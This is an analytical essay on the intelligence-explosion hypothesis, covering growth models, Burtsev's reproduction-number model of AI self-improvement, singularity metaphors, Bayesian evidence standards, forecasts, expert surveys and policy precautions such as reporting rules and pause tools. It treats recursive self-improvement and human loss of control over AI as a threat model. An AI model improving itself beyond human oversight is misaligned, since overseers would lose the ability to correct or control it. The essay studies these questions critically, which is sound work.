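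This sequence is a problem for the clear version of the singularity hypothesis, in which each round speeds up the next until AI is superintelligent. In the example with a three-month minimum, the rounds stop getting shorter after speed has risen only sixteenfold, and almost all later growth is at a constant exponential rate. If a sixteenfold rise is not enough for superintelligence, the clear version is false, even if superintelligence arrives a few years later. The speed of the second exponential and the height of the ceiling then matter most for society, rather than whether growth is still accelerating.

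### What a record of past growth can show

Super-exponential growth in data on recent progress would not establish that a singularity is coming. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the simple power-law model, such growth would have to be hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure never becomes infinite.

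Fast growth also doesn't show that AI is driving its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that more computing power, money or human effort can speed up progress without making the feedback loop self-sustaining. A loop could also be self-sustaining while progress was still slow. To tell whether a loop is self-sustaining, researchers would have to estimate, over several generations of AI, how much each one adds to research and how much harder the research has become.

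Even good estimates of this kind may not stay accurate. Bloom and colleagues found that breast cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, measured by years of life saved per published clinical trial. It then became much less productive, so someone who had extended the trend in 1985 would have wrongly expected returns to keep increasing.

Ord accepts that a measured exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is some evidence against it. But whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the process, and stronger returns later can offset weak returns in one period. Measurement errors make it even harder to tell, since exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 give results only about 5% apart after the first year in the example above. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least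 show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

No finite record, however accurate, could settle whether growth will reach infinity. The series that reaches infinity at year 4 and the series with a three-month minimum are identical for their first four rounds. After three years and nine months, an observer with perfect data could not tell whether growth would reach infinity in three months or never.

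## How much of the case rests on metaphor?

The equations of self-improvement set out what an intelligence explosion would require, but most people meet the idea through metaphors such as a black hole, a bomb, an aircraft taking off or a ladder of minds. Scholarly arguments use the same metaphors, which can make a prediction look better supported than it is.

Proponents can fairly reply that theories often begin as analogies. Darwin, for example, introduced natural selection by comparing it to the way breeders choose which pigeons to mate. A metaphor becomes a model when someone uses it to predict the value of a quantity, because measurements can then count against it. Until then, it may help people picture the claim, but it gives them no reason to believe it.

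### The event horizon

A black hole's singularity and its event horizon are different places. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* explains that the equations of gravity stop making sense at the singularity, much as arithmetic does when someone divides by zero. The horizon lies further out. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, describe it as a critical surface. Once a traveller has crossed it, they write, no force can prevent the final catastrophe, which follows a finite time later. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, physicists can calculate that the horizon is about three kilometres from the centre and that a traveller who crosses it has at most about 15 millionths of a second left.

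Writers on AI have borrowed different features of the event horizon. Vinge's point is that nobody outside can see in. His 1993 essay doesn't use the phrase "event horizon", but it describes science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". Altman's point is that there is no way back. Fortune (2025) said he might be right that we were already past the event horizon, and according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the people building the most advanced AI increasingly agree. Bostrom, in a comparison quoted by The Week, emphasises that the traveller notices nothing while crossing.

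These features occur together in a black hole because a single theory of gravity explains them all. No theory connects them for AI. People might lose the ability to predict what AI will do but still be able to switch it off, or they might lose control of systems whose behaviour is easy to predict.

No one has proposed a counterpart to the black hole's mass either, from which to calculate where the horizon is, so people can place it almost anywhere. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996", by which he meant that the world already had enough resources to create a singularity. His post appears in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), a record of a debate on the Extropians' mailing list. Another participant, Mike Lorrey, had in mind an ordinary horizon, which recedes as we approach it,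 and concluded that nobody would ever reach the singularity. Neither Bostrom nor Lorrey named an observation that would show whether we could already have passed the horizon, as Bostrom's version allows, or never will, as Lorrey's implies.

Vinge came closest to a measurable version of the claim. In 1993 he listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached, including the faster spread of ideas. When he began writing, his ideas had taken decades to enter the wider culture, and by 1993 the delay seemed to be about eighteen months. Someone could measure that delay, but Vinge had only an impression of it, and he admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age.

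Bostrom has elsewhere turned an analogy into a model. People who fear AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) reports that Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. In his model, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy young adult, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years of life.

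A 3% chance of 1,400 years of life gives an average of 42 years, roughly what people alive today can expect anyway. On these assumptions, the "operation" increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The calculation leaves out future generations, and no clinical evidence supports the assumption about ageing. But a critic can identify which number would have to change, and by how much, to reverse the conclusion.

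### The chain reaction

Good's word "explosion" suggests something sudden, violent and soon over. Alan Turing had already used a more exact image in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a few "supercritical" minds, a single idea may set off a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

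The number in Turing's comparison is a reproduction factor, which in a nuclear chain reaction is the average number of further atoms that split because one atom did. If a thousand atoms split at the start, about 117,000 will split in the fiftieth generation with a factor of 1.1, but only about five with a factor of 0.9. The speed depends on how long each generation lasts. Fifty generations take about half a millionth of a second in a bomb, but would take over four years if each lasted a month.

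*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, applies this idea to AI research. He defines a reproduction number

R = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is the amount by which better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing limited the gain. χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and the other steps needed before a new model is ready. σ is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves. Each small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

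Burtsev explores the model with invented values. In one scenario, *a* is 3, σ starts at 2 and half of each gain gets through at first, so R starts at 0.75. That share rises as AI improves, and R peaks at about 1.06. The difficulty of research then grows faster than χ can, and R falls below 1 again before AI reaches human level. The brief supercritical period and the weaker feedback before and after it still bring human-level AI forward by about eleven years.

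The table gives the results for different values of *a*, with all other assumptions unchanged.

| *a* | Highest value of R | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The figures in the table are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the main inputs. He set the 24 years in the first row so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and he chose where to place human-level AI and superintelligence on his scale. In the table, though, feedback affects the second interval much more than the first, so two people whose dates for human-level AI differ by a few years could disagree by decades about when superintelligence would follow.

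Growth in the model also need not be as sudden as a blast. When R first rises above 1, the acceleration may be too slight to distinguish from ordinary progress. The length of the development cycle also limits growth, however much money and effort go into research. An extra gain can at most multiply by R in each cycle, so with an R of 2 and a six-month cycle it can at most double every six months.

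The nuclear metaphor is surprisingly useful in one respect. Two lumps of uranium, each too small to sustain a chain reaction, may sustain one when they are close together. Burtsev finds that AI companies can behave in the same way. Suppose each gain at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further gains there and, through published papers and shared software, 0.4 at the other. Neither company is supercritical alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so someone who studied them separately would miss that the pair is supercritical.

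The chain reaction therefore partly passes the test. It includes quantities that could turn out to have the wrong values, and Burtsev defines AI capability by how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks becomes, so he doesn't need a general scale of intelligence. But he acknowledges that nobody has yet measured *a*, χ or σ directly. Researchers can use the model to decide what to measure. Until they have those measurements, it gives them no reason to think that R is above 1.

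### The take-off

The word "take-off", applied to the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, suggests a long, unremarkable run-up and then a steep climb that begins at a definite moment, as when an aircraft leaves the runway. In the 1998 debate, Vinge distinguished a hard take-off from a soft one and thought a very hard one was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage such complex software.

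The take-off metaphor refers to something measurable, which is how long the climb takes. Bostrom's categories of take-off, which range upwards from minutes or hours, are claims about this duration. In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky also predicted that the singularity would occur between one hour and one year after someone built a machine with superhuman scientific abilities. Such claims can be wrong, which makes take-off a better metaphor than the event horizon.

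However, we can time a take-off only if we know when it began. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to April 27, 2026* (2026) reports that Bostrom has been most surprised by the long era of roughly human-level AI, which had already lasted three to five years. If the take-off began at the start of that era, it has already lasted longer than hours or days. If the AI of those years was not human-level in the relevant sense, the take-off may not have begun. Vinge recalled an extreme example from a 1982 AI conference, where someone in the audience thought that one version of the singularity, in which people and their machines together form a superhuman being, had happened centuries ago.

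Even if people agree on a starting point, the duration only describes the outcome and doesn't explain why the climb should be steep. Explaining that requires the reproduction number, the generation time or some other account of the feedback.

### The ladder of minds

Many arguments about superintelligence place minds on a single ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and machines climbing past them. Chalmers's strict definition of superintelligence depends on this image. The ladder makes it seem natural that machines would pass the human rung quickly, because it is only one rung among many. It also suggests that we would understand them as poorly as mice understand us, and that they might treat us as we treat mice.

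Vinge relied openly on the ladder metaphor. He argued that a truly intelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. When he considered what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he wrote "I have only analogies to point to" and offered the rise of humankind.

In the 1998 debate, the programmer Hal Finney tried to make exact a version of this analogy in which superhuman minds are to us what we are to insects. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so we should ask whether their built-in model of the world works when they encounter humans. It often does. Butterflies avoid us as they avoid other large animals, and fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived off us for a very long time. By the same analogy, we might predict the simpler behaviour of superhuman minds without following their thoughts.

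Finney's version weakens the prediction of total incomprehension, but it still doesn't supply a number. Nobody has measured the distance from mouse to human, and it may be impossible to rank such different minds. The ladder also has no obvious place for groups. Damien Sullivan pointed out in the same debate that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, although a company can build one.

The analogy also leaves out a large advantage we have over mice, which did not design humans, choose what to train them on or test them before release. This makes the history of mice poor evidence that people will lose control of superintelligent machines, though it doesn't show that they will keep it. Proponents don't need the ladder metaphor, because they can define superintelligence task by task and argue about control separately.

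### Curves that turn vertical

Graphs can work as metaphors too. The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, an essay on transhumanism, describes the singularity Kurzweil predicts for 2045 as the moment when progress would curve "into a vertical line", which an exponential curve never does.

The apparent bend in an exponential curve comes from the way people draw it. If a quantity doubles every year, the last three doublings take up seven-eighths of the height of an ordinary graph. The curve therefore seems to turn sharply upwards about three years before the graph ends, whichever year that is. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the growth is a straight line.

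The four-year hyperbola has a similar history. Hanson objected in 1998 that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved. He also doubted that twice as many computer researchers would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the curve as an introduction to positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, but he thought the real process would be faster because it would improve the quality of thought as well as its speed. Chalmers nevertheless presented the same curve in 2010 as an argument for a speed explosion.

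Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why taking this further should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Growth is explosive only if its doubling time shrinks, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

### The critics' images

Sceptics also argue by analogy. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the rate at which the fish run out corresponds to β in the standard model of research. This analogy passes the test more fully than the chain reaction does, because economists have estimated β for several industries, although the low estimate for computer chips doesn't support his argument. A new research method might also open up another pond, as in Burtsev's model, where a breakthrough can raise R again after it has fallen.

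Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, accuse proponents of treating AI as a "figure without a ground", like an object in a picture with no background. The missing background is the rest of human intelligence, including curiosity, intuition, emotion and humour. They don't say how much any of these contributes to research, or which tasks a machine without them could never do. Their main example is a collision of two neutron stars. Automated software almost missed it because of a glitch in one detector, but a scientist found it by checking the data himself. They conclude from this that AI will "never" entirely replace human intelligence, but one failure by one program cannot support that conclusion. The editors admit that their collection contains much wishful thinking and little trustworthy data.

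The best-known sceptical image is the joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for geeks", after the Christian belief that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* used it in 2008. First Things' *Singularity Watch* (2008) quotes the magazine's reason for rejecting Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely: "Because we all know it's wrong." This appeals to shared intuition. Kurzweil may well be wrong, but the joke doesn't explain why.

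### Singularity belief as religion

Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully. Robert Geraci calls the pattern "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson summarise his argument that Moravec and Kurzweil borrow the structure of their predictions from ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Both traditions divide the world in two, which for Moravec and Kurzweil means mind and body, or software and hardware. Both describe people as trapped, in the AI version by biological minds that learn slowly, forget quickly and soon die. Both promise a new world in which people receive better bodies and live forever. The theologian DeLashmutt, in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, finds that Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler give technology the ultimate importance that believers give to God.

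In *Software Immortals* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines the hope of living on as software. She observes that Kurzweil thinks superintelligent humans may create new universes, a power that people usually attribute to God. Moravec, whom she also discusses, fits the religious parallel less well, since he does not picture the future as heaven and wrote that "superintelligence is not perfection".

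The comparison with religion fits some versions of the hypothesis much better than others. Uploaded minds and eternal life are central to Kurzweil's predictions, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs neither. Vinge is somewhere in between. He imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and ended his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's definition of God as mind that has grown beyond our comprehension. But he also wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty, and people who expect salvation don't usually want it delayed.

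A prediction's resemblance to a religious story does not show that it is false, and neither does its origin. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it reminded them of the creation story in Genesis. Astronomers settled the matter by measuring radiation left over from the early universe. Similarly, nuclear weapons are real even though a nuclear war would resemble the Book of Revelation, as a sudden catastrophe that ended the familiar world.

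The resemblance can still be evidence of how people hold the belief. CenSAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse* reports that ideas like Kurzweil's were widespread in the West but practically absent from India in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. This difference would be surprising if people accepted such ideas only because of evidence about computers. Part of the explanation may be that most of the laboratories and their publicists were in the West, but culture probably affects which forecasts people find natural. Culture may also explain why hopes that don't depend on one another, such as an intelligence explosion and eternal life, so often appear together.

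One could therefore test the comparison with religion by looking at how believers respond when predicted events do not occur on time. They should become less confident if they hold the hypothesis as a forecast, but move the dates and remain just as sure if they hold it as a faith. Sceptics who "know" that the hypothesis is wrong should likewise become less confident when machines do things they had ruled out.

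Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues that anyone who asks whether Kurzweil's singularity is accurate has misunderstood the nature of prophecy. On this view, the idea is valuable for what it reveals about how its admirers picture human beings. This would protect Kurzweil from his critics, but he can hardly accept the defense, because he and many other transhumanists say that their philosophy rests on reason and empirical evidence, as The Guardian's essay notes. He also publishes dates and quantities that people can check.

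## What standard of evidence should the claim meet?

Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. For Thorstad, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability (the probability it deserves before we consider the particular evidence for it), and extraordinary evidence is strong enough to make such a claim credible. By this standard, proponents must do more than show that an intelligence explosion is physically possible or offer a few suggestive reasons to expect one.

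Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, makes the principle exact. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and then learns something ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The rule multiplies her odds by ten, to 10 to 99, so her new probability is about 9%. If the evidence were instead a hundred times as likely under the hypothesis, her odds would rise from 1 to 99 to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%.

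People with other priors reach very different conclusions from the same evidence:

| Prior probability | After evidence 10 times likelier if the claim is true | After evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% |

Two people could agree about every experiment and how much it counts, yet assign a claim probabilities of 1% and 81% because they started from different probabilities. Much of the dispute about AI seems to have this form. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, for a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*,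 similarly conclude that people who argue about AI's long-term future disagree less about technical facts than about how to view history and technological change.

A low prior is sometimes easy to overcome. A lottery may have a one in 14 million chance of drawing a particular set of six numbers, but a single newspaper report is enough to convince us that it did, because a newspaper would hardly ever print that set if the lottery had drawn another. Nobody has such direct evidence about a future event, so the prior matters much more for the singularity.

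### What to compare it with

People often base a prior on a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the new one. Thorstad compares AI with ordinary technologies. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. If AI research resembles research on crops, drugs and computer chips, a long acceleration would be very unusual. But better AI, unlike better wheat, does research that can improve it further. Proponents think this feature makes the difference, and the comparison leaves it out, so the comparison supports a low prior but doesn't show that the prior should be tiny.

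Proponents can choose past accelerations in economic growth instead, but what the record suggests depends on its starting date. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, which makes growth above 30% a year look far-fetched. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history. One projection of that longer record has growth passing 30% a year between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky treats this as a reason not to dismiss the idea at the outset, not as a forecast.

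Another approach is to estimate the chance of success from how long people have been trying. It uses an old mathematical rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of days on which it has risen. In the rule's simplest form, after *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). By 2021, researchers had been trying to build human-level AI for 65 years, so the rule gives a chance of 15/81, or about 19%, that they would succeed by 2036. After 10,000 years of failure, it would have given 0.15%. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then helped to run, used less generous assumptions and estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These estimates cover only the arrival of human-level AI, not whether progress would then speed up.

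Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history, but he also considers that the prior probability is low, because there are a great many centuries and only one can be the most important. He argues that this century is unusual enough to start at about 1 in 1,000. To get from there to 15–30%, he needs evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong. He accepts that this leaves him with a burden of proof.

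Vinge's comparison with the rise of humankind can support almost any prior. Life has existed on Earth for around 40 million centuries, and a species like ours has appeared once, so the chance of a similar event in any given century looks negligible. But the one time a far more intelligent kind of mind appeared, it transformed the planet. A single case is a poor basis for estimating a probability. The comparison has some bearing on what might follow superintelligence, but none on whether AI can improve itself quickly, since humans did not arise by redesigning their own brains.

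One could avoid reference classes by dividing the claim into steps. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen uses three: human-level AI within a century, rapid self-improvement after that, and a transformed world as a result. He argues that nobody understands intelligence well enough to justify a probability outside 10–90% for either of the first two, or outside 20–90% for the third. Multiplying these figures puts the probability of the whole claim between 0.2% and just over 70%.

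A reader of Nielsen's blog objected that the answer depends on the number of steps. Six steps, each with a range of 10–90%, would give a probability anywhere from one in a million to 53%. Nielsen correctly replied that splitting a step cannot change its true probability, but then the smaller steps must have higher probabilities than his rule allows. Ignorance alone justifies neither a prior in the middle of the range nor one near zero. Nielsen's calculation does show that someone who puts the chance at one in a million is claiming to know a great deal.

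### Why the weak version needs less evidence

The weak version of the hypothesis cannot be less probable than the strong one, because it requires less. It also has better precedents, since many technologies have improved very quickly for a few years but hardly any have kept accelerating over many orders of magnitude. Suppose the prior probability is 10% for the weak version and 1% for the strong one. Evidence that is ten times more likely if a version is true than if it is false would raise the weak version to 53% but the strong one to only 9%.

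The claim that the singularity is inevitable needs the strongest evidence. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge wrote in 1983 that the process that would cause it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". To be almost certain of an outcome without knowing its cause, he would have needed to rule out every way it could fail to happen. Fisher and Severini contrast this with Bostrom's more modest claim that superintelligence is likely if it is feasible and current trends continue.

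### Can the claim be tested?

Evidence supports a claim only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a claim fits every possible outcome, no outcome is more likely when the claim is true, so nothing that happens can raise the claim's probability.

Open-ended dates bring a claim close to this position. Chalmers allows such long periods that twenty years of slow progress would hardly count against his claim. He also makes an exception for defeaters, which are so varied that a defender could probably find one after any failure. A conditional prediction can be tested if its exceptions are specific. For example, if someone predicts that a kettle will boil in five minutes unless somebody switches it off, we can check the switch. Chalmers's claim would be easier to test if he had listed in advance which events would excuse a failure and how to recognise them.

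Changing the definition has the same effect, because a proponent can replace a definition that has failed with one that has not. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which is sympathetic to the idea, calls the confusion over definitions regrettable and then adds its own. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the event as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This is much better than most definitions, but they admit that they have not worked out how to identify one precisely.

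Some forecasters give dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project whose title gives 2027 as the year of the intelligence explosion. The forecast will fail if 2027 ends without one, provided that the group and its critics agree beforehand on what would count as an intelligence explosion.

METR (2025) defined an acceleration in AI progress precisely enough for people to bet on it. The definition uses "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and halves the amount its algorithms need, its effective compute rises fourfold. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be at least three times the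 earlier pace. The median probability was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in forecasting contests.

METR also asked both groups what would change their minds. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their median estimates would be 20.5% and 18%, which would close most of the gap between them. The superforecasters' estimate would shift as much as if they had seen evidence about two and a half times as likely if the acceleration is coming as if it isn't. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them expected that anyway. There were only 18 participants, so the exact figures mean little, but the month-long projects could soon provide a real test. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends to suggest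 that AI will complete projects of several months by mid-2028.

Coding milestones have turned out to be weak tests for the same reason as the day-long tasks. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, but people who expect an explosion and people who expect steady progress could both have predicted this. The evidence for the hypothesis would be much stronger if, over several generations of models, each generation took less time than the last and brought at least as large an improvement, while computing power and spending grew at their usual rates. The strong version would be much less plausible if AI did nearly all the research for two or three years and algorithms still improved at the old pace.

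AI companies hold much of this evidence privately. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how fast algorithms are improving, how much of the research AI does, and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without such figures, outsiders could wrongly infer from the companies' secrecy that there is little progress or that an intelligence explosion is under way.

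Even a clear acceleration would not settle whether there will be a break in history. METR's participants also estimated the chance of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained.

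### What AI researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence of expert opinion. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, how that might happen, what risks it would bring and what governments should do.

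Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, usually because of limits such as computing power or data. So at least 11 people both named the risk and doubted that growth would be explosive.

The interviewers' definition also makes agreement easier. They described an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining *exponential* growth in AI capabilities. A participant could accept that and still reject the claim that the percentage rate of progress will keep rising.

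Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. There are reasons both to trust and to discount each group's view. Company researchers see new systems first, but people who already expect automated research are more likely to join such companies, which also profit from high expectations. Academics face less of that pressure, but some said colleagues might treat anyone who discussed an intelligence explosion as a crackpot.

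Field and colleagues recruited ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and many participants said their colleagues thought as they did. Agreement is much weaker evidence when people have influenced one another. Suppose one researcher's belief is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The agreement of ten such researchers would multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 1,024 if they had reached their views independently, but by only two if they had all adopted one colleague's view.

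Larger surveys reduce selection bias but ask cruder questions. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent thought there was "about an even chance" that a short argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. About 54% put the chance above 40%, compared with 51% in 2016. But the median respondent in 2016 gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. Many respondents seem to have found the argument plausible without expecting superintelligence to follow very quickly.

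The largest survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), collected answers from 2,778 researchers that October. It shows how much the wording of a question can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the survey's respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

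*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) cites an earlier study by the institute in which a change of wording altered people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. It also criticizes how the institute reported results from its newer panel. The institute said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them which of several scenarios would *best match* reality. Someone could give that answer while thinking that most of the scenario's details would never come true.

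Experts have also both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress, and some recent forecasts were far too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Expert opinion is therefore good evidence that the hypothesis is not absurd, which makes a prior as low as one in a million hard to defend, but it is poor evidence for any particular probability. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that his claims neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one, because no field of experts studied them. Building AI also takes different skills from forecasting how a technology will develop over decades, and Fisher and Severini argue that these debates need other kinds of expertise too.

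### Believing and preparing

A government can prepare for an intelligence explosion it considers unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Suppose an explosion would do 1,000 units of damage, and a precaution would prevent a tenth of it. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth taking when the chance of an explosion is above 1%. If it costs 50 units, the chance must be above 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 9% thinks the hypothesis is probably false, but should still take the cheap precaution and refuse the expensive one.

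Chan and 21 colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, argue for preparing early. They acknowledge much uncertainty, but argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking and that some safeguards take years to build. A government that waited for proof might therefore get it too late to prepare. Their proposals include reporting rules, emergency plans and tools for pausing particular research in data centres.

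This reasoning is dangerous because large enough stakes can make up for almost any lack of evidence. If the damage in the example were a billion units instead of 1,000, even the expensive precaution would be worth taking at a probability of one in two million. Anyone could then win the argument by describing a bigger catastrophe. Karnofsky concedes that people throughout history have claimed enormous stakes for their own causes, and that most must have been wrong.

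Weak claims can also do harm when people act on them. Thorstad notes that the singularity hypothesis helped move charitable money away from global health and towards AI risk. He also discusses people who might have their brains preserved in the hope of a digital afterlife. The procedure is fatal for a living person, so a small chance of an early singularity would be a terrible reason to choose it. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation gives companies and governments a motive to achieve it first. A warning meant to slow AI development could therefore speed it up.

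These replies limit the case for precautions but do not defeat it. The calculation has to include the harm a precaution might do, as Chan and colleagues accept when they warn that a government could abuse its powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Reporting rules are the easiest precaution to justify, because they would do little harm compared with a pause and would produce the evidence that both sides lack. Almost all of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, though they were divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments.

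A government could also prepare strong measures now and use them only if the evidence becomes much stronger. It would have to decide in advance what evidence would be enough, which is as difficult as testing the hypothesis. One of the researchers, a forecaster, observed that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger it is supposed to detect. Another warned that a red line could hold back useful work if governments set it too early, and would be useless if they set it too late.

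## Do long historical trends point to a singularity?

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* that put the world's population at infinity on 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The forecast is a good test of arguments from long trends because it was based on some two thousand years of data and its date has now passed.

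### The doomsday formula

If *t* is the year, the formula is

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The date 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. In most species, crowding slows population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against hunger and other dangers. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population. In their best fit, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, which makes the exponent *p* from the standard model of research about 2.

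The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with World Bank figures from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth over the next year | Actual growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
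| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 17% | 0.8% |

The formula gives about 60 trillion people one day before the end, with roughly two square metres of land each. The real population on 13 November was about 8.3 billion, based on the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July.

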